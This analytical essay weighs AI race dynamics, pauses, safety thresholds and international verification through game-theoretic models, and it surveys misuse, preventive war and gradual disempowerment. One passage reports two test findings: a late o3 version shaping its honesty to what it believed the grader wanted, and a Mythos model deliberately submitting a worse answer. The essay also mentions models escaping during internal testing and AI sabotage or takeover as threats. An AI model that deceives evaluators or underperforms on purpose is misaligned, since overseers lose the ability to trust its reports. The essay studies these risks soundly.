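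Amodei favors voluntary action because he thinks it spreads. In what he calls a "race to the top", recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and other companies then take an interest in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens but considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". He argues that the company encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself so that it can lead on safety. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example without being in first place. Getting every company to copy the industry's best practice isn't enough if that practice still leaves the frontier outside the safety range.

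A company can hold back alone without giving up much if it doesn't promise to wait forever. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which a leading company stops capability research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if others don't follow. The company can define the pause to suit how its own teams work, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Irving doubts that companies would more readily promise to pause only if others do, because they would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about what rivals intend, which companies seldom do.

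Carlsmith argues that if a company's mistake could kill everyone, the law should require it to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. It should be illegal for the company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear standards. He is fairly optimistic that such national regulation could work, because the regulator wouldn't have to build AI itself, just as the US aviation authority doesn't build aircraft. Lifland also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and internal use. He expects disputes over its decisions because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he trusts companies even less to judge the danger of their own work.

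### When to let the frontier advance again

In his March 2026 essay on restraint, Carlsmith warns against picturing a single pause that solves alignment, followed by development at full speed. He prefers standards that apply again at every new level of capability. In the running example, a developer that holds its frontier at 55 until its safety range reaches 70 might then advance to 60, test the new agents, and seek approval before going further. A rule that only forbids development gives the developer no way to show that the next step is safe. It may also prevent researchers from using capable AI for alignment work, which Carlsmith considers the main reason to gain time.

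Approval gets much harder when rival countries have to agree on it. An international body might need details of how an American system works to judge its safety case. The United States would expect anything it showed Chinese inspectors to reach Chinese developers. Secret projects could then use the information, which would shorten the time the agreement was supposed to gain.

The standards also shouldn't be so strict that nobody can meet them. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of death for an average person at about 0.75%, and the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks reductions of that size are easy to achieve for at least a few years. They become harder as the remaining risk shrinks,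 so demanding a formal proof of safety could prolong the delay past the point where it is worthwhile.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, worries much more about stopping too little than about stopping too much. She thinks the harm from too much regulation is minuscule by comparison, and considers it unlikely that people would stop developing AI and then fail to restart for an extremely long time, given how valuable they expect it to be. This is a good argument for pausing when in doubt. It is less helpful for deciding how strict the standard for resuming should be, because delay does some harm even if development eventually restarts.

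A long pause may also become impossible to maintain. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since fewer people would work on capabilities and they would have less computing power for experiments, though automated research could speed progress up again. Carlsmith thinks an agreement limiting computing power could hold for at least a few years, but doubts that one could hold for decades.

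If methods improved at that rate, the countries would have to halve the permitted computing power every eight months to keep the frontier where it was. If the limit stayed the same, after two years developers could build systems that would have needed eight times as much computing power when the agreement began.

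## Applying the model to several competing developers

Suppose company A's best agent has a capability score of 65, and A can safely handle agents up to 70. Company B's best agent scores only 58, but B has weaker monitoring and fewer safety staff, so its safety range ends at 50. An inspector who checked only the most capable agent in the industry would find it safe and miss the danger from B's less capable agent.

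At the earlier hazard of 0.002 a month per point of gap, B's agent carries about a 17% chance of catastrophe over a year, a risk shared by A and everyone else. A's agent adds no hazard, so A can't reduce the risk by holding its own frontier still, but it can give B its monitoring methods. If these raise the top of B's range from 50 to 56, B's gap shrinks to two points and the yearly risk falls to just under 5%. Comparing A's frontier with A's range misses the risk from B, and comparing it with B's range gives a gap of 15 points that neither company has. The model therefore needs a separate gap for each company, and if several companies are outside their ranges, their hazards add up.

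A's frontier can still increase the risk at B, because capability spreads. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that AI companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of cognitive work.) If B stole A's agent, it would have an agent at 65 without the staff and safeguards that make it safe at A. B's gap would rise to 15 points, and the yearly risk to 30%.

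Carlsmith adds that each developer may fear that another will gain power or market share, and may take greater risks to prevent it. More developers make this worse.

### Two firms and one safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Both have the same safety range, whose top rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The more capable firm sets the frontier. Once the frontier passes the threshold, both firms face the hazard, and a catastrophe ends both firms' profits for good.

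Before any catastrophe, firm i earns profit at the rate

e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and the discount rate r is 3. The time unit is arbitrary, and the numbers only illustrate the logic.

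Suppose the firms are tied exactly at the threshold. If both pace, moving at speed g, they face no hazard and their profits grow at rate g(α − β). Each firm's future profits, as a multiple of its current profit rate, are then worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.40

If both race, profits grow faster, but the gap and the hazard grow too. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this changing danger as an effective hazard, λ_eff, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same to a firm. In the example it is 0.9, so racing is worth

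1 / (r − (α − β) + λ_eff) = 1 / (3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345

Both firms would be better off pacing, but whether they do depends on two cutoffs. In the table, a course is "possible" if neither firm could gain by changing course on its own.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
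| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down from 1 to g. If the effective hazard is only 0.3, racing is worth 0.435, more than the 0.40 from pacing. Whatever its rival does, a firm can secure at least 0.435 by racing, so no promise or threat from the rival can persuade it to pace forever.

A hazard that is low in this sense can still be terrible for everyone else. A constant hazard of 0.3 means a 26% chance of catastrophe within one unit of time and a 95% chance within ten. The firms race anyway because they discount distant profits and count only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to pace.

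The upper cutoff is the profit growth that a leading firm gives up by slowing down alone. Because the leader sets the frontier, it can remove the hazard by slowing to speed g, at least until its rival catches up. Above the cutoff, that short period of safety is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up, so always racing is no longer a stable choice.

At 0.9, between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh put one firm on the threshold at 0.20 and its rival behind at 0.10. If the leader slows to 0.5 while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, during which the leader earns 0.150. If both then pace, the leader's remaining profits are worth another 0.220, for a total of 0.370. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to join in, those profits are worth only 0.189, for a total of 0.340. The leader would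 have earned 0.345 by racing from the start. It should therefore slow down if it expects the rival to pace after catching up, and otherwise race.

Pacing also depends on how far past the threshold the firms already are, and voluntary restraint is much easier to achieve before they overshoot it than after. If the hazard past the threshold were a constant 0.9, tied firms that follow Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy would wait for safety to catch up only if the gap were about 0.06 or less. Racing opens a gap of that size in about an eighth of a unit of time. With a larger gap, waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger, so the firms would keep racing.

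Firms that cooperate do not always cooperate on safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that, under some conditions, two firms can both earn more by taking turns running ahead into the danger zone than by pacing.

### Faster safety progress and hidden models

Faster safety progress favors pacing because a firm gives up less growth by slowing to match it. Suppose g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example. The gap opens more slowly, so the effective hazard falls from 0.9 to about 0.45. But the upper cutoff falls further, from 1 to 0.4, so the hazard now exceeds it and only pacing remains possible.

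That won't happen in every case. In the example, the hazard rises by about 6.4 for each unit of gap. If it rose by less than 4, mutual racing would remain possible no matter how close g came to 1, because racing would open only a small gap and do the firms little harm. Safety research can therefore make a race less dangerous without ending it.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also study firms whose new models stay hidden for a lag L before deployment. A firm that secretly races for that long builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's other numbers, the firms can sustain pacing only if L is at most about 0.61, which corresponds to a secret lead of about 0.30. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, they can pace at any lag. If it is below the lower cutoff, they can't pace however short the lag is.

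This supports Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside AI companies, since an evaluator who reports internal progress shortens the lag. But the paper assumes a hidden model creates no hazard until the firm deploys it. A model can escape during internal testing, so the calculation understates the danger of secrecy.

The shared threshold is a bigger simplification. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the firm that is behind never adds danger, whereas company B was behind and caused all of it. B's hazard would remain even if A slowed down, so A has much less selfish reason to slow down alone.

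The threshold also rises at speed g whatever the firms do. If it depended partly on more capable AI labor, the firms would gain less from pacing. Nor can the firms speed up safety research. If they could, each would probably do too little, because its rival would benefit from the safer threshold without contributing to the research.

### Racing for a prize

Gan estimates how much faster companies develop AI when they compete than they would under a common rule. In the model, three companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to capability research. Each company's research adds to the total hazard, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. The companies also compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning it against a rival by 2.5.

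A company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

Here N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. The discount rate counts three times because each company considers only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds to the industry. Under a common rule, all the companies arrive together, so none can win the prize by moving faster. The industry as a whole would accept a month's delay for a reduction of just 0.25%.

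| | Computing power for capability research | Time to AI that beats top experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If only one of the three companies follows the common rule and limits capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two reduce their share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the rule would achieve if all three companies followed it. The share used for capability research also rises with the number of companies, from 11% with two to 95% with four, the most the model allows.

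Gan chose κ so that three racing companies would spend 50% on capability research. The paper therefore works out what could make companies race that fast, but doesn't show that they do. How much the prize contributes to the extra risk from racing is also uncertain. Removing the prize closes 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each company already counted all the hazard from its own research, removing the prize would close only another 39% of the original difference. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, these shares would fall to 69% and 20%.

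Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint than Fudenberg and Koh, largely because the companies in Gan's model choose a speed only once, so they can't reward a rival for slowing down or punish one for speeding up. Real companies can respond to their rivals, but only to what they can see. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how quickly companies learn of one another's progress.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The voluntary accord asks for internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, if the audits led every company to raise its safety share of computing power from 5% to 25%, racing companies would then raise their capability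 research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

Publishing every capability finding at once could also end the race, because no company could get ahead. Gan shows that the companies would then choose the same speed as under a common rule. This result assumes that they also share safety knowledge. If A published everything it knew about building its agent and B still couldn't handle anything above 50, openness would increase the danger. Gan also notes that foreign rivals could use the published work.

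### Whether a careful leader should race

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a situation where each company gains by racing, whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who write mainly about countries, argue that this misdescribes the choice. They use numbers only to rank the outcomes from best to worst.

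| | Usual case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 5 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the left column, racing is always better. In the right column, a country does best to do whatever its rival does, whether that is racing or holding back, much as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rank racing alone lower because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centers, and it might lose control of the AI.

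They rank mutual racing lower partly because it leaves less time for safety research. Using Carlsmith's model, they suppose that racing doubles the speed of development. Developers then replace the AI systems at each level of capability twice as quickly, so each generation of systems has half as long to work on safety. At the earlier rates, the safety range grows six points a year and the frontier ten. If the frontier moved twice as fast, the range would grow only three points, instead of six, while the frontier climbed ten. Competition also draws people and AI labor away from safety and makes it harder to stop after a test shows danger.

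A race would bring more capable systems sooner, but safety research would have made less progress by the time they arrived. This is a good answer to the claim that racing does no harm because safety research needs more capable AI anyway. The answer is weaker if a race also brings in much more computing power and developers give safety research a proportionate share of it. With twice as much safety work each month, the lost time might not matter.

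Supporters of racing can reply that holding back lets someone less careful get there first. Carlsmith's essay calls this danger "inaction risk", a term from the writer Holden Karnofsky. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, adds to the case by saying that Anthropic's ability to do safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. A careful company that fell behind might lose both its influence and the systems it needs to study.

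Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that any rival is certain to race, and take no position on what to do if one were. They argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race by convincing them they have no choice. In 2025 they also doubted that a race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing little in frontier AI and many leading models were open to download. That doubt is now harder to maintain about companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI leaders increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow on their own. Governments may still be able to avoid a race.

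*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) tests the careful-leader argument with two countries. The follower starts six months behind and learns about safety half as fast as the leader normally does. If both race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader instead uses its lead for a 12-month pause devoted to safety research, the risk falls to 29%.

But these figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one reaches AI that beats top experts, perhaps because the winner can use that AI to protect everyone. If the follower keeps developing AI after that, the risk is 99% in the race and 94% with the pause. The risk with the pause falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A careful leader therefore reduces the risk mostly by making others safer, and it can be ahead without doing that.

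A careful leader can increase the risk by slowing down at the wrong time. In the same scenario, if the danger ends at the first arrival, a monthly risk limit on the leader alone raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The limit delays the leader late in the race, when both countries' AI is most dangerous, and gives the less careful follower time to catch up.

### Verifying an agreement between rivals

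Anthropic concluded that a meaningful pause would need the agreement of several well-resourced labs in several countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Such an agreement could hold the frontier back for longer than one country can. In Gan's scenario, the follower would overtake a paused leader after 12 months. If both countries pause for 24 months and keep doing safety research, the risk falls to 7%. This again assumes that the first arrival ends the danger, and the risk is 79% if it does not.

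Each country still has a reason to cheat. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances while the other complies has a chance p of being caught in time, in which case the other restarts development and both end up racing. Compliance pays if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p

which requires p to be at least 32%. Inspectors don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat, but they have to do so before the cheat catches up with the paused leader. At the start of the pause they have 12 months. The less time they have, the more monitoring the countries need, and they will pay for it only as long as it costs less than they gain by cooperating. With Gan's numbers, the inspectors need at least 6.9 months.

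The time a follower needs to secretly reach the leader's frozen frontier shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding computing power that a secret program could use. Catching up takes 8.6 months if the follower starts cheating after one year, but only 5.7 months if it starts after two. The agreement therefore stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, even though neither country's frontier has moved.

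Better terms can make the agreement last longer. If the countries also verify that the follower does as much safety research as the leader, cooperation becomes more valuable and the limit moves to 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the start. Slower growth in computing power would also help, which is a good reason to restrict new chips as well as training.

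Similar rivals have less time to respond. In Gan's scenario, the follower makes 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and that learning slows as it catches up. If the follower instead had as much computing power as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months. At the original monitoring cost, the two could not begin an agreement.

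These dates come from payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. They also depend on Gan's assumption that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive gain, but in the scenario the leader would still reach the final level first after restarting on schedule. A 32% chance of catching a cheater may also be far too low for a government that fears for its survival.

Greater danger doesn't necessarily make an agreement easier to keep. The payoffs above assume milder risks than the rest of Gan's scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, but the agreement is then worth its cost only until month 10.4. If the risk at full speed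 is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little by cooperating that they would stop paying for monitoring almost at once. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going for about five months.

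## Risks and dependencies the model leaves out

An agreement that kept every developer inside its safety range would prevent the catastrophe Carlsmith had in mind, but the world could still face war, dictatorship or a slow loss of human influence. Developers might also misjudge their margins, because the capability frontier and the safety range affect each other.

### When the two levels move together

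John Wentworth objected that separating the safety range from the capability frontier makes sense only if the two are mostly independent, or if most measures change just one of them. He thinks neither is true. He suggested that their average and the difference between them would describe the situation equally well.

Suppose a safety project produces a training method that makes agents follow long instructions more reliably. The agents go astray less often, so the top of the developer's safety range rises from 60 to 64. They also finish much harder tasks, so the capability of the developer's best agent rises from 55 to 65. Anyone who looked only at the range would call the project a success, but the best agent has gone from five points below the top of the range to one point above it.

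Capability progress can also raise the safety range, by giving safety researchers better models to study and better AI labor. Suppose the frontier rises ten points a year and the range rises six, but three of those six points depend on new models. A one-year pause then raises the range by three points instead of six. A developer that starts the pause with a margin of five points ends it with eight, instead of the 11 it would expect if the range didn't depend on the frontier. A developer that starts five points above its range needs 20 months instead of ten to get back inside it. If each point of overshoot adds 0.002 a month to the hazard of catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe during that wait is 9.5% instead of 4.9%.

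Pausing is still better than continuing in this example, because another year at full speed would cut the margin from five points to one. A pause narrows the gap as long as each point of frontier progress raises the range by less than a point. If each point raised the range by more than a point, a developer inside its range would widen its margin by advancing, and a pause would be a mistake.

The help from existing models may also run out. Bostrom assumes that safety progress on a new system comes in an early burst and then slows. If so, a developer that projected its progress from the first months of a pause would expect too much. If the range rises six points in the first year and each later rise is half the previous year's, the total rise never reaches 12 points, and a 15-point gap never closes.

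Some protections depend much less on better models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that laws, political agreements and cultural changes take time, and that faster AI development does little to speed them up. A pause helps more where safety depends on these changes than where researchers are waiting for a better model to study.

In reply to Wentworth, Carlsmith agreed that the levels are not independent. He still finds it natural to think that risk rises with the frontier and that people's ability to make AI safe has to keep up. He also didn't see how Wentworth's alternatives would improve matters. His reply is a good defense of using two levels, but it doesn't justify treating them as independent in calculations. Before adopting a measure, a developer should estimate its effect on both levels and compare the resulting gap with the gap expected without the measure.

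Wentworth's broader objection to the essay *AI for AI safety* was that its categories described the debate about AI rather than future AI systems. His example was its list of objections to relying on AI labor: people may be unable to judge the work, the AI may sabotage it, or the AI may be too dangerous to use. Such a list can sort people's current worries and still miss what will actually go wrong. Carlsmith accepted that his series risked leaning too heavily on the existing discussion, and agreed that it is usually better to start from the ways a plan could fail. But he asked which considerations the list had missed.

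Experiments have since shown that some of these categories describe real behavior. The late version of o3 was honest or dishonest depending on what it thought its grader wanted, and a Mythos model deliberately submitted a worse answer than the one it had. But the list is incomplete, because every item on it concerns an AI system that misleads or overpowers its developer, and some of the most serious dangers don't require such a system.

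### Misuse and war

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks from AI, where "catastrophic" means at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. The risks are a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by the people who control AI, a war to stop a rival from getting AI, an accumulation of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that do what they are told. Solving alignment would by itself remove only the risk of a takeover.

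Raising the safety range for loss of control could make misuse worse, because an obedient agent is a better tool for a coup than one that might disobey. If better training makes the agent at 65 fully obedient, the range rises to include it, but the company's leaders also have a tool that won't refuse an illegal order. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that learning that an AI takeover is unrealistic may raise the probability of misuse.

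This danger can have its own safety range. Its top would be the most capable AI that a company or government could hold while other people could still stop its leaders from using it to seize power. Independent courts and staff who can see how the leaders use the AI would raise that level, and secrecy would lower it. That level would also depend on how capable everyone else's AI is, since an agent at 65 gives its owner much less power if many others have one too.

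Holding the frontier back can also concentrate power, which is one of Carlsmith's main worries about capability restraint. No neutral regulator oversees countries, so restraint may lead to one joint project or to one dominant power that enforces the rules on everyone else. Checking that nobody is secretly improving AI methods could require surveillance that Carlsmith finds extremely scary in itself. And if democracies restrain themselves while authoritarian states don't, the authoritarian states may gain the advantage.

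Fudenberg and Koh mention the worry that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. But unrestrained development can also concentrate power, and slower development gives societies time to build checks against that. Whether a pause helps depends partly on who controls AI during it. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency, and setting an expiry date for the bodies' powers.

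The danger of preventive war depends on how far apart the rivals are and on what each expects. Suppose one country's best agent has a capability of 55, inside a safety range that ends at 60, while its rival's best agent is at 40. If the rival believes that the leader will soon have AI powerful enough to dominate everyone, it may attack while it still can. Safety progress in the leading country could bring the attack forward, because it makes the leader more likely to be able to use such an AI.

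Nuclear weapons make mistaken beliefs about a rival's AI more dangerous. AI might help a country find its enemy's missiles and submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that merely believing an adversary has this ability might undermine deterrence. Governments would do better to watch the size of any lead in AI and what their rivals believe about it, since these risks don't imply a safe level of capability.

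Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the expected approach of very powerful AI could disrupt a society before the AI exists, much as a healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. If so, a developer could stay inside its safety range and still contribute to a catastrophe.

### Slow harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic upheaval, gradually weaken the systems a society depends on. Eventually, a modest shock that the society could once have absorbed sets off a collapse.

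This could happen even if the frontier doesn't move. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of up to 100 units. Each year, the spread of existing AI reduces its resilience by eight units, and repairs restore five. After a little over 13 years, a shock of 60 units would be enough to bring it down. Carlsmith's diagram would show no change, because nobody has built a more capable system.

Jedlička objects that scenarios like this leave out how people respond to harm. The scenarios include feedback that makes the harm worse but none that limits it, and society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. If each unit of lost resilience instead led people to add 0.1 units of repair a year, resilience would level off near 70, and the shock of 60 would never become fatal. Which outcome occurs depends entirely on whether people remain able to respond.

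*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that slow harm could destroy that ability. In its account, economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, governments depend on taxes from citizens, and even dictators need human soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. If AI does all this work, voting and protest may continue but achieve less. States that live on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

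People can lose influence even if no AI system misbehaves. Companies that keep humans in charge lose to those that don't, and governments face similar pressure from other governments. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will have money, but they will depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this process.

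Jedlička is right that a smooth, unopposed slide is unlikely. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument can hold even if people resist, provided the drift weakens strikes, elections and protests faster than people use them to reverse it. Whether this will happen is hard to predict, and earlier technologies are a limited guide because none threatened to replace nearly all human labor.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the drift by tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex laws become. But they leave open where the tipping points are. Kasirzadeh likewise leaves the task of setting a critical threshold for later work, saying it would take risk assessment, historical precedents, expert judgment and regular updating.

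Even a known tipping point would limit how widely people use AI and for what, not how capable the best system is. A thousand agents at capability 50 running a country's ministries could matter more than one at 70 in a sealed laboratory. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that because gradual loss of control has no single agent or event behind it, much of the work of managing it has to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add that responsibility for such harms is spread over so many people and organizations that the usual ways of holding someone accountable don't work well.

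Limits on use are also hard to maintain. The more people give up by observing a limit, the stronger their incentive to evade it, and a country that observes one may fall behind others that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

| Danger | Can it have its own safety range? | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders, such as terrorists | Yes, for each dangerous skill | What the system can do, and who can reach it |
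| Misuse by the people in control | Partly | Checks on the owner, and the owner's lead over others |
| Preventive war | No | The lead between rivals, and what each expects |
| Accumulating disruption | No | Whether damage outpaces repair |
| Gradual transfer of power | No, though limits on use may help for a time | How much institutions still need people |

### Different routes to the same level

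A developer may know how to build an agent at 65 safely and still build it unsafely. The careful method might take nine months and include testing every intermediate version and training that keeps the agent's reasoning readable. A faster method might skip both and take three months. If the range reaches 70 with the careful method but only 50 with the fast one, an agent at 65 is five points inside the range or 15 points outside it, depending on the method. A claim about a safety range should therefore name the method as well as the level.

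The risk from a system also depends on its design. A program that answers questions about protein chemistry and an agent that pursues its own plans for weeks could have the same average score on a set of tests, but the agent has far more ways to cause a loss of control. Carlsmith expects a single scale of capability to mislead, because many of the benefits of dangerous systems may also be available from narrower or less independent ones. He discusses Anthony Aguirre's proposal to build "tool AI" instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith suspects that this would mean giving up more than its supporters hope, but it still offers a developer at the limit of its safety range an alternative to stopping or going ahead.

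Some steps are impossible to undo. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy. The company also can't take back weights that have been stolen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security, of which only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025, they put AI companies at level two or three and thought that no quick fix could get them to level four or five within a few months.

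Suppose a developer releases an agent with a capability of 55 when the safety range for public release ends at 60. Two years later, someone finds a cheap way to remove the agent's safety training, and the limit falls to 50. If the developer kept the weights and withdraws the agent within a month, the five-point gap adds about a 1% chance of catastrophe. If it published the weights and the world's defenses don't improve, the chance reaches 45% after five years. Before a step that nobody can reverse, the developer therefore needs to check that the agent is below the lowest level the limit might fall to while the weights remain useful, not just that it is inside the range on the day of release.

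### A range that shrinks

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the safety threshold can only rise, but a real safety range can also fall because it depends on people, institutions and the balance between attack and defense.

Staff are the most obvious example, since a company whose best security engineers leave may keep their software but lose the people who would notice that it had stopped working. Resources can also disappear. OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to build an automated alignment researcher and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reporting that it had broken the promise. A forecast that counted on the team's work would have overestimated the future safety range.

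The safety range can also shrink because of what others do. If a rival releases an agent that is very good at finding flaws in monitoring software, every company that uses the software becomes less safe, including companies that have built nothing new. Carlsmith adds that AI could degrade a society's backdrop capacity as well as improve it. A government that depends on AI for its information and advice may become worse at regulating AI, so the slow harms can make a sudden loss of control more likely.

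Suppose a developer always keeps its frontier five points below the top of its range, and about once every two years some event lowers the range by eight points. Each year there is a 39% chance that at least one such event puts the developer outside its range, however careful it is about building new systems. The developer needs a margin larger than the biggest sudden loss it considers plausible, or a way to withdraw its agents quickly. It also needs to keep checking old safeguards, since a safety case that was sound in January may no longer be sound by June.

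### The price of waiting

Carlsmith's diagram shows only danger from AI, so it leaves out the risks of halting capability progress inside the safety range. About 170,000 people die every day, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, for whom refusing is also dangerous, and he rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette.

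If success would extend 40 remaining years of life to 1,400, as he assumes, an immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years instead, the limit would be 33%. The calculation has an uncomfortable implication. It would also approve of a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years, since the average is then 42 years. Most people would reject that deal, so they evidently care about more than average life expectancy.

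Waiting nonetheless prolongs exposure to other risks, and some proposed delays are long. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wants to postpone superintelligence until 2040. Suppose it would otherwise arrive in 2030 with an 8% chance of killing everyone, and that ten more years of safety work would cut this to 2%. If safe superintelligence ended the other risks Carlsmith counts (0.75% a year of death for an average person, 0.1% a year of existential catastrophe), the chances of avoiding death and existential catastrophe would be as follows.

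| | Launch in 2030 | Launch in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| An average person alive in 2030 | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Humanity as a whole | 92.0% | 97.0% |

Waiting is slightly worse for the average person but clearly better for humanity. If the starting risk were 75% and the delay cut it to 40%, waiting would be far better for both. A long delay is therefore easy to justify when the risk is high, but harder to justify to people alive today once the risk is fairly low.

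Bostrom's timing formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay, because it assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. An average of 40 remaining years of life would imply a 2.5% death rate only if everyone had the same chance of dying every year, but most deaths come in old age. Over ten years, the assumption raises the estimated loss from roughly 7% of the population to 22%. Carlsmith also thinks the 2.5% figure is significantly too high.

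Delaying superintelligence would harm some people more than others, because people who are old, ill or very poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose than people who are young and comfortable. Better medicine would also reduce the harm of delay. Bostrom imagines becoming confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years might then add no more to people's risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now.

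Waiting is riskier if the world grows more dangerous during the delay. AI just short of the human level could spread the ability to make biological weapons or help start a major war. Carlsmith notes that this is a reason for any pause to come earlier, before AI systems with those abilities are widely available. A developer choosing between two pauses of equal length should therefore compare what existing AI would let people do during each, as well as how much safety work each would allow.
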